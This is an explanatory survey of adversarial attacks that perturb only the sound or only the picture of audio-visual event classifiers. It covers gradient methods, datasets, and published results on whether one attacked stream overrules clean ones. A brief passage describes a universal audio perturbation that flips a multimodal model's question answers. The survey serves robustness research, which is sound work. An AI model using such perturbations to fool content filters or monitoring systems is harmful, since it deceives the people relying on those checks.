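# Adversarial attacks on the sound or the picture alone in audio-visual event classifiers

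## What is an audio-visual event classifier, and what does it mean to attack one stream?

An audio-visual event classifier is a neural network that labels a short video clip using both its soundtrack and its frames. Given a ten-second clip of a dog barking in a yard, it computes a score for every event on a fixed list, including "dog barking", and labels the clip with the highest-scoring event. The sound and the picture are the classifier's two streams. Researchers combine them because one can contain evidence that the other lacks. For example, the dog may bark off camera, or traffic may drown out its barking while it stands in full view.

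An adversarial attack is a small change to the input, computed so that the classifier gets the label wrong while a person notices little or nothing. In an audio-visual classifier, a joint attack alters both streams, and a single-stream attack alters only one. After an audio-only attack on the barking dog, for example, the network still receives an untouched picture of the dog. The clean stream often fails to prevent an error in the fused prediction, the label that the classifier gives after combining the two streams. Published experiments disagree about which stream is easier to attack.

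Researchers expect audio-visual event classifiers to be used for content filtering and home monitoring. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube automatically screen uploads for material that may break their rules, and that home cameras such as Nest and Ring presumably run audio-visual models too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, list breaking glass, barking and screaming as events that a security camera should catch. An uploader controls the whole file and can alter whichever stream takes less effort. An attacker near a camera probably has less choice, since playing a sound into a room is easier than altering what the lens records. The attacks below change digital files, though, and a perturbation played through a loudspeaker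 would also have to work despite the room's echoes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, argue more broadly that physically separate sensors seldom fail at the same moment, so a designer should plan for a fault in one of them.

### From a clip to a label

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, attacked a simple classifier. Its sound input is a six-second waveform sampled 11,025 times per second, or 66,150 amplitude values. Its picture input is one frame from the middle of those six seconds. An audio encoder with eight convolutional layers reduces the waveform to a feature vector of 512 numbers, and a visual encoder, the 18-layer image network ResNet18, reduces the frame to another 512. Fusion, the step that combines the two vectors, here just places them end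 to end. A final linear layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Since the last layer is linear, the score of class k is a sum with one part for each stream:

s_k = w_k,a · f_a + w_k,v · f_v + b_k

Here f_a and f_v are the feature vectors of the sound and the picture, the w's are learned weights and b_k is a constant. The clean picture of the dog adds a fixed amount to the score for "dog barking". An attacker who moves f_a far enough will outweigh that amount, because the sum puts no limit on the sound's contribution. How far a small change to the waveform moves f_a depends on the encoder.

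Audio networks more commonly start from a spectrogram than from a waveform. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the sound into short overlapping windows, measures the energy at each frequency in every window, and takes logarithms. In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) turned one second of sound into a spectrogram of 199 windows by 257 frequency bands, which their network processes like a greyscale image. A log-mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands whose spacing follows human hearing, narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones. Li and colleagues (2020) used 64 such bands and 400 time steps for a ten-second clip. An attack perturbs whatever the network takes as input, so Tian and Xu altered the waveform, which anyone can play back, while Li's group altered the spectrogram.

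Networks also differ in where they fuse the two streams. Early fusion joins them at or near the input, for example by attaching picture features to the spectrogram before the audio encoder processes it. Middle fusion joins the features partway through and lets further layers work on the combination. Late fusion runs two complete classifiers and merges their class scores. These definitions follow Li and colleagues (2020), but other authors define the terms differently. *Audio-Visual Event Localization in Unconstrained Videos* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses "late" for joining features after the layers that model time, which is middle fusion under Li's definitions. Anyone comparing results on "late fusion" therefore has to check which kind of network the label describes.

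### The datasets and what their labels name

Six collections of clips recur in this literature, five of them from YouTube. The largest is AudioSet, introduced in Gemmeke, Freedman and Lawrence's *Audio Set* (2017). Its labels name sounds, and annotators verified the sounds they heard in each clip, according to Google's *A large-scale dataset of manually annotated audio events*. Each ten-second clip can carry several labels, but they don't mark when a sound occurs. Tian, Shi and colleagues built AVE, a subset of AudioSet, under a stricter rule that each event, such as a dog barking, must be both visible and audible. AVE is small but still in use. *Open-Vocabulary Audio-Visual Event Localization via Complex-Valued Fusion* (2026) adapts it into a test with categories the model was not trained on.

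Kinetics-Sounds is a subset of Kinetics, a dataset of YouTube videos that crowd workers labelled with human actions. Arandjelović and Zisserman kept the 34 actions that seemed likely to be both seen and heard, such as bowling, tap dancing and playing the violin. They warned that the soundtracks are still noisy. Loud music often covers the sound of bowling, and a video of someone shovelling snow may have only a music montage for sound.

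Papers use different versions of Kinetics-Sounds. Kinetics later dropped some of the original classes, so *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2020) uses 32. Tian and Xu used 27 classes, and their fused classifier reaches 72.42% accuracy on clean clips. Li and colleagues (2022) used 34, and their fused classifier reaches 86.5%. The Kinetics-Sounds results in the latter two papers therefore come from different clips and class lists, and from models with different clean accuracy.

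MIT-MUSIC, from *The Sound of Pixels* (2018), contains solos and duets on eleven instruments, and its sound and picture match closely. Tian and Xu could obtain 520 of the solos and set aside 104 for testing. Each test clip therefore accounts for almost one percentage point of accuracy, and a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. With their 3,103 test clips from Kinetics-Sounds, the interval extends less than two points either side of 50%.

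Chen, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *VGG-Sound*, built the VGGSound dataset with little manual labour. They wanted every sound to have a visible source, so they ran image classifiers over a million YouTube videos to find moments when the source was in view, then used an audio classifier to remove clips spoiled by speech or music. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *VGGSounder*, had people annotate the test set again and found that sound and picture do not match in 48.43% of its clips. This is a serious flaw for testing single-stream attacks. If a clip is labelled "dog barking" but no dog appears in the frame, an audio-only attack has no unaltered visual evidence of a dog to overcome, so its success does not show that the sound outweighed the picture. The class list also contains both "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow", so an attack that shifts the label from one to the other would count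 as a success even though the two labels mean the same thing.

*Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2018) presents EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of 55 hours of video from 32 people who wore head-mounted cameras in their own kitchens. Each action label pairs a verb with a noun, such as "peel onion". Yang and colleagues fed their classifier three inputs from this dataset: the frames, the sound and a separate record of motion between frames. An attack on one input leaves two clean, which should make the classifier's task easier than in the two-stream case. A later release, EPIC-Kitchens-100, holds 100 hours of video and 89,977 annotated actions, according to *Multi-Modal Temporal Convolutional Network for Anticipating Actions in Egocentric Videos* (2021).

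| Dataset | Clips | Classes | What the labels name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | 2,084,320 | 527 | sounds, often several per clip |
| AVE | 4,143 | 28 | events both seen and heard |
| Kinetics-Sounds, original | about 19,000 | 34 | human actions |
| Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu | 15,516 | 27 | human actions |
| Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues, 2022 | 23,611 | 34 | human actions |
| MIT-MUSIC | 685 | 11 | instruments |
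| VGGSound | 199,467 | 309 | sounds with a source meant to be visible |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 39,596 | 125 verbs, 331 nouns | actions as verb and noun |

### Accuracy and mean average precision

When each clip has one label, papers report accuracy, the share of test clips for which the highest-scoring class is the right one. Top-5 accuracy counts a clip as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would score about 9% on the eleven instruments of MIT-MUSIC and 0.3% on the 309 classes of VGGSound, so an attacked classifier with 5% accuracy is below chance on MIT-MUSIC but well above it on VGGSound.

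AudioSet clips have several labels, and papers that use the dataset report mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision scores for all classes. The average precision for barking is based on a ranking of all test clips by their score for that class. For each clip that contains barking, we calculate the fraction of clips from the top of the ranking through that clip that contain barking, and then average these fractions. If three test clips contain barking and rank 1, 3 and 4, the fractions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. An attack that pushes the three clips down to ranks 5, 8 and 9 lowers it to 0.26.

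A ten-point fall in mAP is not equivalent to a ten-point fall in accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a different class takes the top score, whereas mAP depends on how clips rank against one another within each class. Under a joint attack on Kinetics-Sounds, for example, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 5.0% and an mAP of 0.513 for the same model. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked clips that end up with a wrong label, so a higher number means a more fragile classifier.

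### The attacker's problem

Write x_a for the sound, x_v for the picture, y for the correct label and F for the whole classifier. The loss L is the quantity that training makes small. For the one-label classifiers here it is normally the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that F gives to the correct class: a probability of 90% for "dog barking" yields a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 10% yields 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for perturbations δ_a and δ_v that raise it:

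maximise L(F(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v), y), subject to ‖δ_a‖ ≤ ε_a and ‖δ_v‖ ≤ ε_v

Tian and Xu posed the problem in this form, as did Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*. The perturbation budgets ε_a and ε_v are the largest changes the attacker may make to the audio and the video. In an audio-only attack ε_v is zero, and in a video-only attack ε_a is zero. Yang and colleagues extend the definition to any number of streams, with one perturbed and the rest clean. They measure the model's sensitivity to the perturbed stream by how much the average loss rises compared with clean data.

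The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one input value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that changes two samples of a waveform by 0.03 and −0.04 has an L-infinity norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 0.05. Under either norm, a change in amplitude is not directly comparable to a change in pixel brightness, so setting ε_a equal to ε_v does not mean the two streams are treated equally.

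The strongest possible joint attack does at least as much damage as the strongest possible single-stream attack with the same budget for that stream, because the joint attacker can leave the other stream unchanged. Real attacks only approximate this maximum, so if a published joint attack does less damage than its single-stream counterpart, the optimisation probably failed to find the strongest joint attack.

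The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong label. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a targeted attack as one where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for that label. Li and colleagues left targeted attacks out of their 2020 study, reasoning that the extra condition makes an attack less potent.

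### One gradient step, and many

All the attacks here rely on the gradient, a list that gives, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_a′ = x_a + ε_a · sign(∂L/∂x_a)

A toy classifier with one number for the sound, x_a, and one for the picture, x_v, illustrates the step. Its score for "dog barking" against everything else is s = 3x_a + x_v − 1. A positive score means the classifier picks "dog barking", and the probability it gives that label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A clip of a barking dog with x_a = 0.3 and x_v = 0.4 has a score of 0.3, a probability of 0.574 and a loss of 0.554. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − 1, or −0.426. Multiplying by the weights gives −1.277 for the sound and −0.426 for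 the picture, so lowering either input raises the loss.

An audio-only step with ε_a = 0.15 lowers x_a to 0.15. The score drops to −0.15 and the probability to 0.463, so the label flips even though the picture has not changed. A video-only step of the same size lowers x_v to 0.25, which leaves the score at 0.15 and does not change the label. The budget needed to reach the decision boundary is 0.1 for the sound and 0.3 for the picture, in inverse proportion to their weights. Sound is the weak stream here only because the example gives it the larger weight, and the picture would need the smaller budget if the weights were swapped.

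The derivative with respect to the sound contains p, which depends on the picture. With stronger visual evidence of a dog, say x_v = 0.9, the derivative shrinks in magnitude, from −1.277 to −0.930. Only its size changes in the toy example, but in a deep network its sign can change too. An attacker who wants the best audio-only perturbation therefore runs the sound through the fused model with the clean picture and differentiates the fused loss, as in the formulas of Tian and Xu and of Li and colleagues. A perturbation computed on a sound-only classifier ignores the picture, so it will generally be less well suited to the fused model.

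Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones of size α, and after each step an operation P brings the perturbation back within the budget:

δ_a ← P(δ_a + α · sign(∂L/∂x_a))

At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at x_a + δ_a. Under the L-infinity norm, P clips every value of the perturbation to the range from −ε_a to ε_a. Under the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length, and P shortens the perturbation to length ε_a if it is longer. Both papers from Li's group print the L2 step with a minus sign, but maximising the loss requires a plus. On the toy classifier, three PGD steps of 0.05 end at exactly the same point as one FGSM step of 0.15, because the gradient there never changes sign. A deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the clean input soon becomes a poor guide to increasing the loss. PGD is the stronger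 attack because it recomputes the gradient. Tian and Xu ran ten steps, as did Yang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues ran twenty in their 2022 experiments.

The momentum-based iterative method (MIM) follows a running sum g of past gradients instead of the latest one:

g ← μ · g + (∂L/∂x_a) / (sum of the absolute values of ∂L/∂x_a)

x_a ← x_a + α · sign(g)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier steps the sum g retains, and the budget applies as in PGD. Directions that alternate from step to step cancel out in g, while those that persist build up. This steadies the search and can carry it past a poor local maximum. This method did the most damage of the three in Tian and Xu's experiments.

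### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and MIM all need the gradient of the model under attack, so an attacker who uses them on the target itself must have its weights. This is called the white-box setting. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model, the surrogate, and applies it to a target whose weights are unavailable. To study transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained eight fused classifiers on Kinetics-Sounds, one for each combination of two visual encoders, two audio encoders and two fusion rules. One of the eight served as the surrogate and the other seven as targets. An uploader facing a platform's private filter also lacks the target's weights, so white-box figures are best read as the damage an attacker could do with full access.

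A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker adds to many different clips. In 2020 Li and colleagues computed one for the sound on the AudioSet training set, leaving each clip's video unchanged, and then added it to the whole evaluation set. A universal perturbation can be reused without further computation, which would suit someone who uploads in bulk. Because it isn't tailored to each clip, it does at most as much damage as the best possible clip-by-clip attacks at equal budgets. The 2022 paper from Li and colleagues also uses the term "universal perturbations", but its formula takes the maximum separately for each clip. It is therefore not entirely clear whether its figures measure universal or clip-by-clip attacks, which matters for any comparison with Tian and Xu, who attacked each clip individually.

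## Can a perturbed stream overrule a clean one?

Before 2021, researchers generally expected a second stream to make a classifier harder to fool. Li and colleagues quote a survey of multimodal machine learning which suggests that several recordings of the same phenomenon may allow more robust predictions. If a dog is both audible and visible, either stream is enough for the right label, so corrupting one should have little effect. People benefit from similar redundancy when they watch a speaker's lips in a noisy room. But Tian and Xu point out that human perception can fail too. In the McGurk effect, a speech sound paired with the lip movements of a different sound makes people hear a third sound.

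Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed that a linear fusion model is not guaranteed to withstand noise added to one of its sources. They also formulated the adversarial version of the problem but, according to Yang and colleagues, ran no experiments on it. Two papers at the 2021 computer-vision conference CVPR later tested it experimentally.

How well the clean stream seems to protect the prediction depends heavily on the baseline. If an attacker alters the sound, the fused classifier still has a clean picture, so it ought to do at least as well as a classifier trained on pictures alone. A less demanding baseline is a sound-only classifier under the same attack, which has no clean input.

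### Sound and a single frame

Tian and Xu trained the network described earlier on each of three datasets, along with a sound-only and a picture-only classifier. On clean clips, fusion adds five to seven percentage points to the accuracy of the picture alone:

| Dataset | Test clips | Both streams | Sound alone | Picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 104 | 88.46% | 59.62% | 81.73% |
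| Kinetics-Sounds | 3,103 | 72.42% | 35.99% | 66.08% |
| AVE | 402 | 70.40% | 29.85% | 65.17% |

The attacked accuracies need more care, because the paper prints different figures for what looks like the same attack. For FGSM on the MIT-MUSIC picture, one table has 25.00% and another 45.19%. The captions in the published version explain the gap. In the main results, single-stream attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.12 and joint attacks had 0.06 for each stream. In the experiments on defences, and in those on AVE in the appendix, every attack had 0.06. Sorted by budget, the fused classifier's accuracies are:

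| Dataset | Attack | Sound attacked, 0.06 | Sound attacked, 0.12 | Picture attacked, 0.06 | Picture attacked, 0.12 | Both attacked, 0.06 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | 51.92% | 50.00% | 45.19% | 25.00% | 15.38% |
| MIT-MUSIC | PGD | – | 13.46% | – | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| MIT-MUSIC | MIM | 20.19% | 6.73% | 16.35% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | 36.40% | 33.38% | 26.35% | 15.08% | 8.09% |
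| Kinetics-Sounds | PGD | – | 6.22% | – | 1.90% | 0.77% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | MIM | 11.18% | 3.87% | 9.63% | 1.55% | 0.32% |
| AVE | FGSM | 40.55% | – | 24.88% | – | 8.71% |
| AVE | PGD | 20.15% | – | 11.44% | – | 1.99% |
| AVE | MIM | 15.17% | – | 10.20% | – | 0.25% |

(For the joint FGSM attack on Kinetics-Sounds, the main results have 8.18% instead of 8.09%, a difference of about three clips.)

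The absolute scale of these budgets is less certain because the appendix plots and the captions differ by a factor of ten. The plots show accuracy against attack strength on an axis that runs from 0 to 12 and is labelled in thousandths, so it ends at 0.012, a tenth of the largest budget in the captions. The two would agree if the label should read hundredths. This doesn't affect comparisons within the table, but it does affect any claim about how audible the perturbations were.

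On MIT-MUSIC, the picture-only classifier gets 85 of the 104 clips right. The fused classifier, given the same clean pictures and sound attacked with FGSM at 0.12, gets 52 right. With MIM instead of FGSM, it gets 7. Tian and Xu report this last result as a drop of 91.76%, which is relative to the picture-only accuracy and equals 75 percentage points.

In every column of the table where the attack alters only one stream, the fused classifier does worse than a classifier trained on the other, clean stream alone. The gap is narrowest on AVE, where the fused classifier scores 24.88% after FGSM on the picture and the sound-only classifier scores 29.85%. That difference is 20 clips out of 402, which is small enough to be chance, but it grows to 79 clips under MIM.

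FGSM probably overstates how much the clean stream protects the classifier. On MIT-MUSIC, doubling the sound budget reduces the number of correctly classified clips from 54 to 52 under FGSM, but from 21 to 7 under MIM. The larger budget allows more damage, but FGSM's single step fails to find it. The MIM figures are therefore better evidence of whether one stream can overrule the other.

A fused classifier withstands an attack on one stream better than a classifier that uses only that stream. An FGSM attack at 0.06 on the sound cuts the sound-only classifier's accuracy to 0.00% on MIT-MUSIC, 1.87% on Kinetics-Sounds and 1.24% on AVE, so the clean picture lets the fused classifier get a large share of the clips right. Clean sound helps with fewer clips. With the same attack on the picture, the fused classifier scores 26.35% on Kinetics-Sounds and the picture-only classifier 18.72%. Under MIM,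 those figures fall to 9.63% and 5.77%. The clean stream therefore offers some protection, but less than discarding the attacked stream would.

The fused classifier is ahead of the clean single-stream classifier when neither stream is perturbed, and Tian and Xu's plots show it falling behind once the perturbation budget is large enough. When a joint FGSM attack alters both streams, the fused classifier scores slightly higher than an attacked picture-only classifier on MIT-MUSIC (15.38% against 11.54%) but lower on Kinetics-Sounds (8.09% against 18.72%).

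Tian and Xu also looked at a network that uses the sound to weight different parts of the picture. It divides the frame into a grid and compares the sound's feature vector with the features at each position. The better the match, the more that position contributes to the visual feature vector. On clean clips, the largest weights fall on the source of the sound, such as a cello being played or a pack of cards being shuffled. After an attack on the sound alone, they fall elsewhere, even though the frame is unaltered. The evidence consists of example images without a measured error rate, but it suggests that a perturbed sound can both add false evidence and weaken the evidence that such a network extracts from the clean picture.

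### One attacked stream against two clean ones

In their EPIC-Kitchens experiments, Yang and colleagues attacked one of the model's three input streams and left the other two clean. The frames, the motion record and the sound spectrogram each pass through their own Inception network (a standard image architecture). A small feed-forward network combines the three feature vectors, and the model pools the results over time before it predicts a verb and a noun. An action counts as correct only if both are right. The attack used PGD, with L-infinity budgets of 8/256 for frames and motion and 0.8 for the spectrogram.

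Attacking any one of the three streams cut action accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%, although Yang and colleagues had expected the two clean streams to help, at least compared with a single-stream model under the same attack. Verb accuracy fell from 59.0% to between 0.1% and 0.2%. This is well below the 0.8% expected from guessing uniformly among 125 verbs, so the attack pushed predictions away from the correct verb rather than just obscuring it.

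They also tried a simpler kind of fusion, sometimes called soft voting, which trains a separate classifier for each stream and averages the scores. Action accuracy again fell from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever stream they attacked, even though the other two streams were clean. An attack that perturbs the features instead of the input had the same effect on both kinds of fusion.

A targeted attack, which aimed for the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip, reduced accuracy slightly less. Under concatenation, action accuracy fell to between 2.0% and 2.6%, and verb accuracy was 16% to 19%. Some of the remaining verb accuracy is probably an artefact, because common verbs recur across the dataset and the target verb will sometimes be the correct one.

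The streams of EPIC-Kitchens may not be very redundant, in which case two clean streams couldn't rescue a prediction that depended on evidence found only in the third. Yang and colleagues' "oracle" models test this. For each attack, they trained a model on only the two other streams, as if someone had known in advance which stream to ignore. They did the same for object detection on KITTI, a driving dataset, and for sentiment analysis of video film reviews on CMU-MOSI. The table gives action accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens, average precision for cars on KITTI, and accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment on CMU-MOSI, all in per cent and with concatenation.

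| Task | Affected stream | All streams clean | Stream left out | Stream attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | picture | 30.2 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | sound | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| KITTI | camera image | 93.5 | 90.4 | 14.3 |
| KITTI | depth from lidar | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.6 |
| KITTI | depth from stereo cameras | 93.5 | 92.8 | 3.6 |
| CMU-MOSI | sound | 79.8 | 78.6 | 56.9 |
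| CMU-MOSI | video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| CMU-MOSI | text | 79.8 | 69.8 | 39.5 |

On EPIC-Kitchens, removing the sound lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, while attacking it eliminates all 30.2 points. KITTI provides the most direct evidence that losing a stream's information doesn't explain the damage. Leaving out the lidar lowers the car detector's performance by only 0.3 points because the other streams contain nearly everything it needs, yet attacking the lidar destroys almost all of its performance. The damage is smaller on CMU-MOSI, but accuracy there isn't comparable to accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens' 125 verbs, since random guessing would score 50%. Replacing a single word per sentence lowered CMU-MOSI accuracy below that level.

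The experiments use one perturbation budget per stream, and on EPIC-Kitchens every attack reduces accuracy to zero. They show that one perturbed stream can overrule two clean ones at these budgets, but not how small a perturbation would be enough or which stream is most vulnerable.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A missing stream contributes nothing to the scores. An attacked stream contributes evidence for a wrong class, with no fixed limit on its strength. Invented scores for three classes, added across the two streams as in Tian and Xu's linear layer, show the difference:

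| | Dog barking | Siren | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, clean | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound, clean | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound, attacked | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum with clean sound | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum with no sound | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with attacked sound | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Without the sound, the classifier still picks "dog barking", with 94% probability. With the attacked sound, it picks "siren", with 99% probability. The picture's scores are the same in both cases, with the dog 3 points above the siren. The attacked sound puts the siren 8 points above the dog, so the siren wins by 5. In general, a single-stream attack succeeds when the false margin it creates exceeds the combined true margins of the clean streams.

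Adding a clean motion stream with the same scores as the picture does not change the result. Two of the three streams now score the dog higher, but the siren still has the higher total, 8 to 6. Averaging the scores gives the same order. Soft voting over raw scores gave Yang and colleagues no protection because it counts the size of each stream's margin, whereas a majority vote would count each stream once.

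The outcome changes if each stream's scores go through a softmax before averaging, since no stream can then contribute more than a probability of one. With picture, motion and attacked sound, the dog wins by 62% to 36%. With only picture and attacked sound, the siren wins by 52% to 47%, because the attacked stream is more confident than the clean one. Limiting each stream's contribution helps most when several clean streams agree with high confidence, which they often won't in a classifier with a clean accuracy of 30%.

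The perturbation budget doesn't set such a limit, because it restricts the input and not the features. Ordinary training doesn't either. On clean clips, a strong score from the sound is usually good evidence, so the network learns to act on it, and the training data has no examples in which a very strong score from one stream is the sign of an attack. Similarly, Tian and Xu suggest that audio-visual models are susceptible because they are meant to make full use of both streams, and that a better model would recognise which stream is under attack.

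The baselines in both papers, the picture-only classifier and the oracle models, were built without the other stream, so they measure how much information the clean streams contain. A fused classifier that suddenly received silence might do worse than these baselines, because its weights were learned with both streams present. The zeros in the sum above represent an ideal case of missing evidence.

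The same arithmetic underlies a theorem that Li and colleagues published in 2022. It proves that there is a clip on which perturbing one stream, by no more than it takes to flip that stream's own prediction, changes the fused network's label. This is a weak result, because it requires only one such clip, and the proof chooses one on which the streams already disagree. In the proof's two-class linear model, the sound has a score of −s, which favours the correct class, and the picture has a score of +t, which favours the wrong one. If t is larger than s, the fused label is wrong before any attack. Otherwise the attacker only has to raise the sound score to −t/2 to make the sum positive. If both streams favour the correct class, the clean stream makes the attack harder, because the attacker must push the sound score far enough past zero to cancel the picture's. The theorem doesn't establish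 how common either kind of clip is. In the same paper's experiments, an attack on the sound left accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds almost unchanged, so a perturbed stream can overrule a clean one but doesn't always do so.

One stream can also overrule the others with no attacker involved. In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models label emotions separately from a transcript, a description of the voice and a description of the face, then summed the confidences for each label. They use the term "modality sabotage" for a confident error in one stream that overrides the other evidence. In their tests, the sound was the most frequent source of confident errors. They caution that if the fused label matches one stream's error, that stream didn't necessarily cause it, since other streams may have supported the same wrong label.

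More recent work has moved from classifiers to models that answer questions about a clip. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a universal perturbation of the sound and left the video and the question unchanged. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, it flipped 96% of the answers that the model VideoLLaMA2 had got right. On Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances, the same perturbation flipped only about 14%. A perturbation trained on Music-AVQA itself flipped 89%, so the lower rate is not evidence that the clean video protected the model.

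## Do attacks on the sound do more damage than attacks on the picture?

Attacks on the sound do more damage in some experiments but not in others, even on the same dataset. On Kinetics-Sounds, one group found that attacks on the sound did nearly all the damage, while another found that attacks on the picture did. In most published comparisons, the more damaging attack targets the stream that contributes more to the classifier's accuracy. There are exceptions because a stream can influence the label more than its contribution to accuracy would suggest.

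### A classifier with a weak sound stream

The strongest evidence that sound is the weak stream comes from *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024), by Yang, Wei and colleagues, a different group from Yang, Lin and colleagues, who attacked the EPIC-Kitchens classifier. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained a fused classifier on a version of Kinetics-Sounds with 31 classes and about 22,000 ten-second clips. Each stream has its own ResNet18 encoder, and a linear layer scores the joined features. The picture encoder receives three frames, from the start, middle and end of the clip. The paper doesn't give the size of the sound input or mention any pretraining for the encoders.

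The classifier labels 64.3% of clean clips correctly. PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0 lowers this to 11.0% when it alters the sound, but only to 61.6% when it alters the picture. The sound attack therefore reduces accuracy by 53.3 percentage points and the picture attack by 2.7. Yang, Wei and colleagues also tried the fast gradient method (FGM), which uses the whole L2 budget in one step along the gradient. Accuracy is 14.3% when FGM alters the sound and 61.6% when it alters the picture. PGD's extra steps reduce accuracy by another 3.3 points for the sound attack and make no difference for the picture attack.

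The gap doesn't depend on the choice of 1.0 as the budget. Over a range of L2 budgets, attacks on the sound did more damage to all four classifiers tested, one with ordinary training and three trained with methods intended to make them more robust. The estimated share of clips that could withstand any perturbation of a given size was also lower for the sound than for the picture.

The joint attacks used a smaller budget of 0.5. The joint PGD attack reduces accuracy to 26.8%, which is less damage than the attack on the sound alone does with a budget of 1.0. On this classifier, an attacker gains more by doubling the sound budget than by also perturbing the picture.

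Removing the sound lowers the classifier's accuracy to 23.0%, while removing the picture lowers it to 48.0%. The classifier therefore has a modality preference for sound, meaning it bases its decisions mostly on that stream.

The classifier does worse with attacked sound (11.0%) than with no sound (23.0%), so the perturbation must be adding misleading evidence. It does better with an attacked picture (61.6%) than with no picture (48.0%), so it is still getting useful information from the frames. An L2 budget of 1.0 is apparently too small to make the picture misleading overall. The experiment shows that this would take a larger budget for the picture than for the sound, but it can't show that the classifier would withstand a larger attack on the picture.

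The paper also reports the same comparison for nine other training methods. Gradient Blending, On-the-fly Gradient Modulation and Prototypical Modal Rebalance are meant to stop one stream from dominating training. Adversarial training adds attacked clips to the training data, and mixup adds weighted averages of pairs of clips. The paper's own method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), strengthens the less reliable stream and then adjusts how much each stream counts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD at an L2 budget of 1.0.

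| Training method | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | No sound | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 15.7 | 65.6 | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| On-the-fly Gradient Modulation | 65.1 | 11.6 | 62.4 | 20.7 | 46.3 |
| Prototypical Modal Rebalance | 68.9 | 15.2 | 64.9 | 31.5 | 48.4 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 62.7 | 31.4 | 57.6 | 23.9 | 46.6 |
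| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 36.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 14.7 | 62.6 | 25.6 | 45.0 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 32.7 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 46.4 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| CRMT with mixup | 74.4 | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The attack on the sound does more damage than the attack on the picture in every row. The gap ranges from 23.4 points, for CRMT with adversarial training, to 50.8 points, for On-the-fly Gradient Modulation.

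Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's preference for sound, but that preference explains only part of it. With CRMT, the classifier no longer depends more on the sound: it scores 59.1% without the sound and 56.0% without the picture. Yet the attack on the sound lowers the score by 43.1 points and the attack on the picture by only 7.6, whereas dependence alone would make the picture attack slightly more damaging. When adversarial training is added, removing the picture lowers the score by 21.5 points and removing the sound by only 13.6, but the sound attack still does over four times as much damage as the picture attack. The remaining gap presumably reflects how strongly each encoder responds to a perturbation of a given L2 size, and this network's sound encoder seems to respond much more.

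Attacks on the sound also do more damage in a different kind of network, a transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound with one frame per clip as its picture input. Its accuracy is 22.8% when PGD alters the sound and 43.1% when PGD alters the picture. Adding the first step of CRMT to the training hardly changes this. The classifier then has a clean accuracy of 47.1%, which falls to 23.7% under the attack on the sound and 42.8% under the attack on the picture.

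The VGGSound result is less surprising than the Kinetics-Sounds result because VGGSound's labels name sounds rather than actions and its pictures often don't match the sound.

### A classifier with a weak picture stream

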